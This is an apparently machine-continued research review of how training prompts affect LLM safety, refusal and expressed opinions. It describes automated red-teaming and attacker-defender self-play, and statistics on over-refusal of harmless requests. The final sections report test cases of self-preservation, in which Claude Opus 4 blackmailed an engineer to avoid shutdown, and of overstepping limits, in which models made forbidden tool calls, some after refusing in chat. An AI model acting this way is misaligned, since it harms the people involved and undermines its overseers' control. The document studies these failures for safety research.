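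Scores based on novelty are more promising, because a harmful request can look unusual even when the policy answers it confidently. Bai and colleagues detected most harmful requests by measuring how far the requests' internal representations lay from those of ordinary helpful ones, training on few or no harmful examples. The information criterion from experimental design also favours unfamiliar comparisons, but it would still need a judge that recognizes the harm.

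Selection can also remove harmful requests that the policy already handles well. If all eight answers are refusals, their rewards are nearly the same, and a filter that selects for differences in reward will drop the prompt. Training then continues on ordinary requests, where compliance is rewarded, with nothing to maintain the refusals. Exempting quota prompts from difficulty and uncertainty filters is therefore safer.

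### Human red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. In Bai and colleagues' study, an early example from Anthropic, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers in conversation. At each turn, the model offered two answers and the worker chose the more harmful one. Reversing these choices gave comparisons for training the reward model.

| Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
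|---|---|---|
| Initial models | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The resulting models were much harder to provoke than models trained only for helpfulness. But as the table shows, almost all the red-teaming took place before the weekly updates began. The new comparisons in the last phase came from models that kept changing, but none of these comparisons tested for new weaknesses.

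Another problem was that workers were instructed to choose the more harmful answer. The conversation continued from that answer, so the later turns contained few examples of good responses to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues recommend asking workers to choose the better answer instead, so that a model could learn to explain its objection or talk the user out of the plan.

### Automated red-teaming in rounds

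Human red-teaming is slow and expensive, so later work had language models write the attacks. MART, which Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, developed at Meta, trains an attacking model and a target model in turn. It started with about 1,700 harmful prompts written by people, sorted by category of harm and style of attack. Each round had four steps:

1. The attacker sees a prompt that worked before and writes a similar one.
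2. The target answers, and two reward models score the answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. Prompts that led to unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker.
4. Answers that are both safe and helpful become training examples for the target.

This is supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, but the same prompts could supply preference pairs for DPO. The target model was the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The table gives the share of its answers that the safety reward model classified as unsafe.

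| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On the held-out prompts, human raters saw a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of about half. This figure is more trustworthy than the 85% reduction measured by the reward model, because that model had also chosen the training examples.

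The process stopped after four rounds because the attacker no longer found enough weaknesses to train on, though many may have remained. Ge and colleagues suggest bringing in people or other methods of attack at that point. The attacker also learns only from successes, so a category it fails to exploit early could disappear from its prompts. A fixed quota of starting prompts in each category would prevent this.

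### Self-play between an attacker and a defender

In MART, the target stays fixed while the attacker writes a round of prompts. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use one model as both attacker and target and update both roles together. They train it by reinforcement learning with a safety classifier as the judge, so the method is fully online but does not use DPO.

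The attacker receives one of 26,000 starting prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless but similar in form. For example, one harmful prompt is a request for a program that deletes government files, and its harmless counterpart is a request for a program that reads public ones. The attacker rewrites a harmful prompt to hide its intent, or a harmless prompt to make it look suspicious. The defender earns one reward for avoiding harmful content and another for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. The attacker earns the opposite of these rewards, plus a reward for keeping a harmful prompt harmful and a harmless one harmless.

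Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. Suppose a refusal always scores zero and unsafe answers score below zero. The defender can then guarantee a score of zero by refusing everything. If any prompt led to a negative score at equilibrium, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing. The judge therefore rates every answer safe at equilibrium. The proof does not cover harm that the judge fails to recognize, and real training may never reach equilibrium.

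The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. Both trained versions also learned from ordinary example answers, to preserve conversational quality.

| Measure | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to WildJailbreak attacks | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers to WildGuardTest attacks | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful answers to DAN attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
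| Harmless look-alike prompts answered (XSTest) | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Self-play worked better than fixed attacks on the first two tests and equally well on the third. The largest gain came on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting prompts. Judges not used in training also found improvements, but the success rate of an attacker that plans over several turns fell only from 76% to 66%.

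Updating the defender along with the attacker kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its prompts ended up using the same tactic. With self-play, which trains both, no tactic exceeded 30%. The prompts may still cover few subjects, because the attacker rewrites the prompts it receives and the reward doesn't favor new categories of harm. The starting prompts therefore still need a quota for rare harmful requests.

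### Prompts from real use

Logs of real conversations show what people ask and how they phrase it. Some serious situations involve a small share of users but still a large number of people. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, talk about suicide in a given week. Another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A bad answer to these users could cause serious harm, even though their requests aren't malicious.

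OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve the model's answers in such conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the model's compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, and from 77% to 91% on prompts about suicide. This suggests that targeted work on a rare category can help a lot. However, the update changed more than the prompts, so the gain does not show what extra prompts alone would achieve.

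Very rare requests are difficult to find in logs. If a type of request appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations, collecting 50 examples means searching about 5 million conversations. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would return 45 real examples among about 50,000 false alarms. A reviewer would read roughly 1,100 flagged conversations for each real example. A stricter classifier would reduce the work, but it would probably miss the unusual wordings that are most useful for training.

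Real conversations can also show whether training worked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have a new model write the next answer. They tested this on about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their predictions before looking at real use. When a behaviour's frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test built from challenging prompts.

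Challenging prompts may reveal how a model fails, but they evidently reveal little about how often it will fail in ordinary use. Even 100,000 conversations are too few to reliably include the rarest behaviours. OpenAI notes that a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. Conversation logs also contain only what users have already tried, so they are a poor source of new attacks.

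### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A deployed model may answer millions of times as many requests as a developer can test. If each of a million daily requests has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model will give one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on 63% of days.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from small tests. They measure the elicitation probability of each request, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour. Even if every answer in a test is safe, some requests will have come closer to failure than others. The method extrapolates from the closest:

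1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each request in a test set of a few hundred or more.
2. Take the ten highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that one request in $n$ exceeds.
3. Fit the curve $-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$, where $C$ and $k$ are constants.
4. Extend the curve to the number of requests expected in deployment.

The form of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare values. For example, suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The logarithm of the highest elicitation probability then moves a third of the way to zero with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, $n$. The curve predicts a highest probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

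Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fits the whole distribution.

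Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every request would have cost too much. Angell and colleagues offer a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, which gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference:

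$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(x,y_i).$$

Here $q$ is the unsafe version, which writes the $K$ answers $y_i$, and $h$ is 1 if a judge considers an answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the policy gets a weight of 1/1,000. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The unsafe version could also supply the harmful answer in a preference pair when the policy almost always refuses. Such pairs would be off-policy, and Angell and colleagues did not test them in training.

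Judging these estimates also requires a suitable measure of error. Squared error hardly distinguishes a probability of one in a million from one in a thousand, and logarithmic error becomes infinite if the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a measure that avoids both problems and can penalize underestimates more heavily.

A developer could forecast each category's risk after every round and raise the quota where it is highest. Jones and colleagues tried something similar for red-teaming, using forecasts to decide which of two models should write the attacks for a given budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was better more often. When the difference between the two models was large, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

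The forecasts apply only if future requests resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. So a low forecast for ordinary requests is not a reason to remove a category from the quota.

### Refusing harmless requests

Too many harmful prompts can teach a model to refuse harmless ones. If the shares in the first section's example were reversed, so that the harmful prompt made up 90% of training, the model with one shared parameter would refuse the harmless prompt 83% of the time. Even a small increase in wrongful refusals matters because harmless requests are much more common in real use. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, wrongly refusing another 1% of harmless requests means refusing about ten more of them for every harmful request the model receives.

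Bai and colleagues had this problem with their early models, which recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A simple refusal gets a high score on almost any harmful prompt, so the policy learned to avoid harm long before it became as helpful as it could be. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Ge and colleagues report that Llama 2-Chat used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data.

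Over-refusal can also be temporary. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model during safety training and found that spillover from harmful prompts raised its chance of refusing ordinary prompts to about 10% in the early and middle stages. A short round of training could therefore end while over-refusal is at its worst.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes refusals of harmless requests to harmless cues that often appear in harmful prompts, which models learn to treat as reasons to refuse. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 300 of 1,000 harmful training prompts and in 20 of 19,000 ordinary ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Refusal is the right answer to 94% of the training prompts that contain the word, so a model could do well by refusing whenever it sees "kill". Replacing 300 of the ordinary prompts with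 harmless ones that contain "kill" lowers the figure to 48%, so the model has to learn to recognize what the user is trying to do.

Harmless look-alike prompts of this kind are the usual remedy, and they make up half of the starting prompts in Liu and colleagues' self-play. In their comparisons, another safety method, LLM-LAT, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. The model trained with self-play answered 94.8% of them.

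However, balanced prompts were not always enough. Liu and colleagues kept half of the starting prompts harmless but removed the private reasoning that normally comes before each answer. The Llama model then answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts in another test, compared with 93.6% with the reasoning.

Training on harmful requests doesn't always cause over-refusal, either. Kumar and colleagues trained only on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, yet their models refused almost none of the harmless prompts in XSTest. One possible reason is that a safe answer need not be a refusal. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes "safe completions", which give as much help as safety limits allow, for example by answering in general terms without dangerous details. If the preferred answers include these as well as refusals, the policy is less likely to learn that refusing is always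 the safest way to get a reward.

Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones need their own quota, matched to the harmful prompts in each category and language. Otherwise, a model might learn to distinguish harmful questions about computer security from harmless ones in English, but refuse all such questions in Hindi. An overall refusal rate could hide this, but testing both kinds of prompt separately in each category and language would reveal it.

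## How the training questions shape the opinions a model expresses

Most developers agree on how a model should answer a request for help with a weapon. Many other questions, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, have no agreed answer, and training on them can move a model towards one side. This effect depends on which questions the training prompts include and which answers the judge rewards. Studies often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the choice of prompts matters.

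Suppose answers to a question can take one of two sides. Let $s$ be the share of prompts that raise the question, $c$ the fraction of their preference pairs in which the two answers take opposite sides, and $p$ the fraction of those pairs in which the judge prefers the first side. If the policy starts at the reference, the average push towards the first side is proportional to

$$s\,c\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

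Suppose a round has 20,000 pairs. If $s=1\%$ of them come from prompts about a disputed question, the two responses take opposite sides in $c=10\%$ of those, and the judge prefers the first side in $p=70\%$ of the pairs that disagree, then only 20 pairs compare the two sides, and the first side wins 14 of them. Choosing prompts changes $s$ directly, but this has no effect on opinions if the policy always takes the same side or if the judge favours each side equally often.

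### Small changes on standard preference data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models' opinions through SFT and preference training. They took their test questions from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. They measured a model's opinions as follows:

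1. Save copies of the model at regular intervals during training.
2. Sample five answers to each question from each copy.
3. Have GPT-4o estimate the probability that an answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral.
4. Average these probabilities over all the answers on a topic.

The "drift magnitude" is the change in one of these averages between two points in training. The "drift time" is the fraction of training that passes before the average nears its highest or lowest value. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

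SFT changed opinions early and often strongly. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat became 38 points more likely to stay neutral on immigration, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. When trained instead on Alpaca, a dataset of model-written instructions and answers, the same model became 15 points more supportive and hardly more neutral. Both shifts were toward the most common stance in the training data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

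WildChat also shows why questions and answers should be examined separately. Its questions came from real users, but GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and 62% of the neutral answers in a sample were refusals. Much of the neutrality that models learned from WildChat therefore probably came from GPT-3.5's refusals rather than from the users' questions.

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, another public preference dataset. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy. They concluded that this stage changed opinions little or not at all. On UltraFeedback, support for abortion, immigration and climate action rose by 1 to 7 points with DPO, 5 to 20 with PPO and 11 to 27 with SimPO. Their conclusion is fair for DPO, but the 27-point rise with SimPO is larger than some of the changes from SFT.

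### When the two answers take opposite sides

In most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same position. To test whether this explained the small changes, Bhatia and colleagues selected 9,453 prompts related to the 11 topics from those datasets. They used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write one answer for each side, then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of the rewarded position for the Llama model trained on WildChat.

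| Topic and rewarded position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |

DPO can change opinions, so its small effect when training on UltraFeedback is not inherent to the method. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards positions it rarely took after SFT. This fits the immigration result but not the abortion result, where the model went from opposing abortion in at most 10% of answers to at least 90%.

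The differences between the three methods are harder to interpret. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, so its larger changes may come partly from larger steps.

Unlike in the standard datasets, every prompt in the new dataset concerned one of the 11 topics and nearly every pair contrasted two positions, so both $s$ and $c$ in the formula above rose. The experiment therefore can't show whether UltraFeedback had little effect because few of its prompts involve values or because its paired answers rarely take different positions.

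A lack of disagreement seems the more likely reason, because prompts on these topics were not especially rare. All 9,453 came from the standard datasets, and they would make up about 8% of the pairs in the versions used for training. Some of them, however, ask for facts rather than opinions.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed only the answers. They used the opening prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversies, and tried to train models towards each end of two scales from international values surveys. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. A GPT-4o judge chose the preferred answer in each pair and compared the trained model with the original.

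The trained models beat the originals only about half the time when the answers were independent samples from one model or came from the 21 models in the original PRISM data. Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Training on these answers raised win rates to 70–90% for SFT, DPO and GRPO. Value-laden prompts were therefore not enough to change the model's values, because the answers also had to disagree.

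This is a particular problem for online DPO, where all the answers normally come from one policy. On a separate set of everyday prompts, four independent samples included at least one answer with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Doubling the samples to eight would raise this to 28% at most, while asking for four different answers in a single request raised it to 60%. Raising the sampling temperature did not reliably help, because more varied wording does not necessarily mean more varied values. A team could ask for several different answers in one request when the prompt is about values, but those answers would no longer be ordinary samples from the policy.

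### How a small majority becomes a large one

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's opinions follow the judge's when the answers do disagree. They used multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed, which left 200, 156 and 104 questions, respectively.

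The study used half of the questions for training, with 25 rewordings of each, and kept the other half for testing. The share of training examples that favoured the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, giving 11 mixtures. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B in five ways, each starting with SFT. Unless a test required otherwise, every stage before the last used an even mixture.

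The agreement score is the share of the model's answers that match the first group, excluding answers that match neither. A model amplifies an imbalance if its score is further from 50% than the training mixture is. For example, a model that agrees with Democrats 75% of the time after training on a 60% Democratic mixture has an amplification of 15 points. The table averages the published scores across the models and groups, excluding the 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures. The highest possible average amplification is 25 points.

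| Training stages | Amplification on covered questions | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +13 | −9 |

On the questions covered in training, the models were more one-sided than the data in 44 of 45 combinations of model, group and training path. On the other questions, the models' answers still changed, but the negative scores mean that they were less one-sided than the data. For political party, agreement was on average 35 to 36 points from an even split on covered questions and 19 to 26 points on the others. For education, the averages were 30 to 37 points and 9 to 14 points. Most of the change on uncovered questions came as the mixture rose from 30% to 70%, and the answers levelled off after that.

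For DPO, the mathematics predicts amplification. If the judge prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the difference in their implicit rewards is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ideal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

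Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. If the reference policy is equally likely to give either of two answers and 60% of labels favour the first, the ideal policy gives the first answer 98% of the time, with odds of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. This happens because DPO treats the modest majority as evidence of a difference in reward and then heavily favours the answer with the higher reward.

Part of the measured effect arose because Liu and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely option. A model that gave one option a probability of 60% would count as choosing it every time. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for every training path, most for SFT, but did not disappear. It mostly went away when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Agreement then followed the mixture fairly closely, though a one-sided mixture still produced a one-sided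 model.

A more serious problem is that the models seem to have learned option numbers as well as opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, the effect of the training mixture reversed in most cases. Survey options usually run from one end of a scale to the other, so a model can agree with a group more often just by favouring high or low numbers. This preference would carry over to new questions in the same format, which weakens the evidence that opinions spread to questions outside the training set. *Value Drifts* avoids this problem because its models answered in ordinary prose.

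### Removing an opinion the model already has

DPO may fail to correct a one-sided model even when the training data is balanced. In the equation above, the last factor equals one when $p$ is one half, so the ideal policy is the same as the reference. Balanced labels favor neither answer, so training on them with DPO doesn't push the model to change how often it gives each one.

Liu and colleagues found much the same in practice with Llama models that SFT had made almost entirely Republican or almost entirely Democratic in their answers. DPO on a balanced set left both models close to where they started. The Republican model became neutral when 70% of the labels favoured the Democratic answer, but the Democratic model stayed Democratic when 60% favoured the Republican one. By the equation, a 70% majority cancels reference odds of about 4,800 to 1, while a 60% majority cancels only 58 to 1.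 In contrast, a second round of SFT produced a neutral model from any starting point when the mixture was roughly even.

GRPO could not make the Republican model neutral even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because all eight sampled answers were Republican. Online DPO would have the same problem because the policy would have to write both answers, whereas this study gave DPO answers from both groups. Adding more prompts on the subject would do little unless the opposing answers came from a source other than the policy.

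Later corrections were also easier to undo. Liu and colleagues halved the change that the last training stage had made to each model's parameters. This switched about half of the answers back in two-stage models whose last stage had reversed an earlier preference, but switched 1% or fewer in those whose last stage had kept it. Models that had been neutral throughout followed instructions to give the other side's answer 58% of the time, compared with 2% to 14% for models that had favoured one side throughout.

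Replacing the reference with the current policy each round lets such preferences build up. Suppose 55% of labels go to one side in every round, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy starts out neutral. With a fixed reference, the ideal policy gives that side's answer 88% of the time, however many rounds there are. With a moving reference, the figure rises to 98% after two rounds and 99.8% after three.

### What follows for the choice of prompts

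Liu and colleagues changed which answers earned a reward while keeping the questions and the number of examples the same. Their main results show that including a question lets the judge's preferences affect the model, possibly in an exaggerated form, but not what happens when the question comes up more or less often. If a judge slightly favours one side on abortion, a batch with many abortion prompts can turn that into a strong preference in the model.

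One of their additional tests comes closer to varying the prompts. They mixed 2,500 opinion examples with up to 12,500 examples from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so that opinions made up as little as 17% of the SFT examples. Amplification fell slightly with the first 2,500 general examples but did not fall consistently as they added more, so diluting the opinion prompts was not a reliable remedy. But they never changed the number of opinion examples, so the test does not show what would happen if a developer removed some.

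A direct experiment would fix the judge, the method of sampling answers and the total number of pairs, then vary the share of value-laden prompts from, say, 0.1% to 10%. A second set of runs would keep that share fixed and vary how often the answers disagree. No published study of online DPO appears to have done this.

A model can pick up opinions even when its training leaves out value-laden prompts. Liu and colleagues had pairs of models with opposite opinions answer ordinary tasks in common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, then trained smaller models on those answers. On the questions covered in the larger models' training, agreement differed by an average of 63 points between the two larger models and by 2 to 6 points between the smaller ones. The transfer was weak but appeared with all three kinds of task. This matters most for teams that train on another model's answers, because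 they would not see the problem by checking the prompts alone.

### Whose questions and whose judgements

If a question can change a model's opinions only when someone includes it in training, the people who supply prompts have some influence over those opinions. In PRISM, each participant wrote prompts and rated answers from up to four models. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about something important to the participant, and two about something controversial in the participant's community.

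These instructions strongly affected what people asked. When asked for controversy, people talked more about abortion, gender and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. When the request was open, they talked more about recipes, travel and popular culture. Personal characteristics also mattered, but less consistently. After accounting for the instructions, 11% of the associations between these characteristics and topics were statistically significant, compared with 1% expected by chance. For example, participants born in the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel.

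People from different backgrounds still asked many of the same questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants wrote nearly identical prompts asking whether God exists. Participants often disagreed about the answers even when their questions matched, so the judges need to be representative even if the questions already are.

The subject of a conversation also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7B ranked highly in controversial conversations but not in open ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Changing the mix of prompts could therefore reward a different style of answer, even with the same judges.

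When people judge answers to their own prompts, the mix of prompts also determines the mix of preferences. Suppose group A prefers a religious answer to questions about grief 80% of the time, and group B prefers it 20% of the time. If A supplies 70% of the prompts, the religious answer wins 62% of all comparisons. Ideal DPO with $\beta=0.1$ would then train an initially neutral model to give that answer 99% of the time, assuming the prompts don't reveal the group. With equal numbers of prompts from each group, the model would stay neutral. When the prompts do reveal the group, perhaps through language, the model can learn a different answer for each.

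PRISM's participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. When Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone, the average rating across the population was higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were less satisfied. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of the US conversations it appeared in.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built after their experiments, separates questions from judgements more clearly. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Some conversations began with a preset prompt, and others began with a prompt the participant wrote, which shows what that person would choose to ask. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts,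 so the dataset also shows how far people disagree about the same question.

A survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries showed the need for better answers. Opinions varied widely within each country, but almost all of the 21 language models tested in English leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of the people surveyed. Without a deliberate effort to vary the answers, many participants would have seen nothing close to the answer they wanted, even with well-chosen questions.

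Other projects focus on particular countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM ratings to build separate reward models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, so it changes the reward model rather than the prompts. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers the 22 countries of the Arab League. Its test questions are about aspects of each country's culture that are missing from the training data, so they can show whether training on some customs helps with others.

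Prompts written by a model need a similar check, because they may differ from what people in a given country would ask. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) compares the topics and wording of model-written questions with those of questions that people in 18 countries posted on Yahoo! Answers. A developer could compare each new batch of prompts with questions from the intended users in the same way, and add human-written prompts on topics the batch covers too little.

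## Whether good behaviour carries over to situations outside the prompts

A prompt set can include enough rare harmful topics and a fair range of opinions but still leave out most of the situations the finished model will face. One of the widest gaps is between chat, where the model only writes answers, and agentic work, where it also calls tools. These are functions that let it send emails, change records or run code, often with nobody checking each step. If safety training uses only chat prompts, the model's behaviour with tools depends entirely on how it generalizes from chat.

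### Blackmail in tests of Claude 4

In the best-documented case, Anthropic researchers gave models from several developers control of email accounts in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns that it will be shut down and finds evidence that the engineer responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

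In a longer version of that post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- the rewards used in safety training accidentally encouraged such behaviour;
- the behaviour was a side effect of training for other abilities;
- safety training left a gap, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining, the first stage of training on a large body of text.

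They now think the gap is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools. Pretraining text includes many stories about AI systems that turn against people, and the model may have treated the test as the start of another one.

Several results fit this account. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety-focused post-training on a smaller model, misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although these texts did not target the test scenarios. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness then reduced misalignment further, which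 would be surprising if safety rewards had caused the misalignment.

The evidence that ability training didn't cause the bad behaviour is weaker. The reinforcement-learning runs used only environments that target harmlessness, so they could not reveal side effects of other training, such as training on coding. The success of the stories doesn't identify the cause either, because they might counteract bad behaviour whatever its cause.

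Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced blackmail by Gemini 3 Flash largely to the answers in its SFT data. The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini model twice on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, once with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with answers from the Olmo dataset. Blackmail persisted only with the Gemini answers, a difference that missing prompts can't explain.

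About 540 of those prompts led one of the models to role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. A developer who finds bad behaviour may therefore need to keep the prompts involved and supply better answers.

Training on stories about good AIs doesn't always help, either. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on the same number about AIs that behave badly. Both models then went through reasoning training with no safety component. On agentic tests, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set of documents. Anthropic used a different kind of document, which may explain why its result differed.

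### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

If chat training leaves a gap, models from other developers should also refuse requests in chat that they carry out with tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval.

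The table shows how often each model made an unsafe call in the ordinary version with tools. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat | Unsafe call after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
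| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat predicts safer tool use, but only weakly for some models. Qwen3-14B was almost as likely to make an unsafe tool call on requests it had refused in chat as on other requests. Command R looks safest mainly because it rarely used tools. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The chat and tool versions have the same intent, but the tool versions name particular tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The checks wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools.

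Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found that a pattern of activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The weaker refusal signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

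A model can even refuse and act in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, through scenarios with simulated tools. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in their final message. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 harmful-request runs (about 5%) even when the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message, included an instruction to check that each action was authorized. Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound, because a model that looked up private data and then declined to share it would also count.

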